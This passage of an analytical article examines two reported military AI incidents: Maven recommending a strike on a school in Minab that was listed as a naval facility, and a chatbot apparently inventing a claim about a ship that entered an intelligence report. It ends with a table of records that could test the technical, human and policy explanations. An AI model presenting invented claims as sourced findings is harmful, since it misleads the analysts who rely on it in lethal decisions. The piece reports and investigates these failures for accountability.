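In Minab, the false information was already in the official record. An officer who doubted Maven's recommendation and looked up the building in the target database would have found it listed as a naval facility and been reassured. Finding the error required newer images, the 2019 note or an ordinary map.

The false claim about the ship seems to have appeared when the chatbot combined its sources. If so, the analyst could have caught it by reading those sources. A model that never hallucinated would probably have prevented the false report, but it would still have repeated the outdated label on the school.

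The House Democrats blurred this distinction in their October letter. In a passage that Wilkinson quotes, they wrote that the public had a right to know if the military had killed schoolchildren on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". Maven's advice may well have been faulty, but the reported cause was a bad record rather than something the system made up.

Minab therefore adds little to the technical explanation of the ship episode. It is more relevant to the human and policy explanations, because in both cases people reportedly trusted a system's output during a fast-moving war. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also listed staffing cuts among the causes, which is more direct evidence against Pentagon policy than anything public about the ship. But Minab involved a different command, tool and kind of decision.

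### Which records would settle it?

The government probably holds enough information to test each explanation of the ship episode.

| Explanation | Record | What would support the explanation | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | The chatbot's log and the documents it used | No document supports the nuclear claim | A document makes the claim, or the analyst put it in the question |
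| Technical | The chatbot's first answer and the finished report | The first answer includes doubts that the report leaves out | The analyst added the false claim by hand |
| Human | The review trail, showing who approved the report and which documents they opened | Someone skipped a check that the rules required | Reviewers did every required check and still missed the error |
| Policy | The analyst's orders and any targets for using AI | Supervisors demanded AI use or dropped a review step after December 2025 | The analyst ignored an order to check the answer or not to use AI |
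| Policy | The approval file for the chatbot | Officials waived testing to meet a deadline | The command had tested and approved the tool before Hegseth's push |
| Policy | Corrections to SOCPAC's reports before and after December 2025 | Serious errors became more common as AI use grew | The error rate stayed the same or fell |

The chatbot's log is the best place to start, because it could quickly rule out the technical explanation. It would be much less useful for judging the role of policy, since it records the question and answer, but not whether the analyst was in a hurry, or why.

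The corrections would be the most useful record for judging the policy, but also the hardest to interpret, because a command that starts looking for AI errors will find more of them even if its analysts are making fewer. Investigators could avoid this problem by checking random samples of reports from before and after December 2025 against their sources in the same way.
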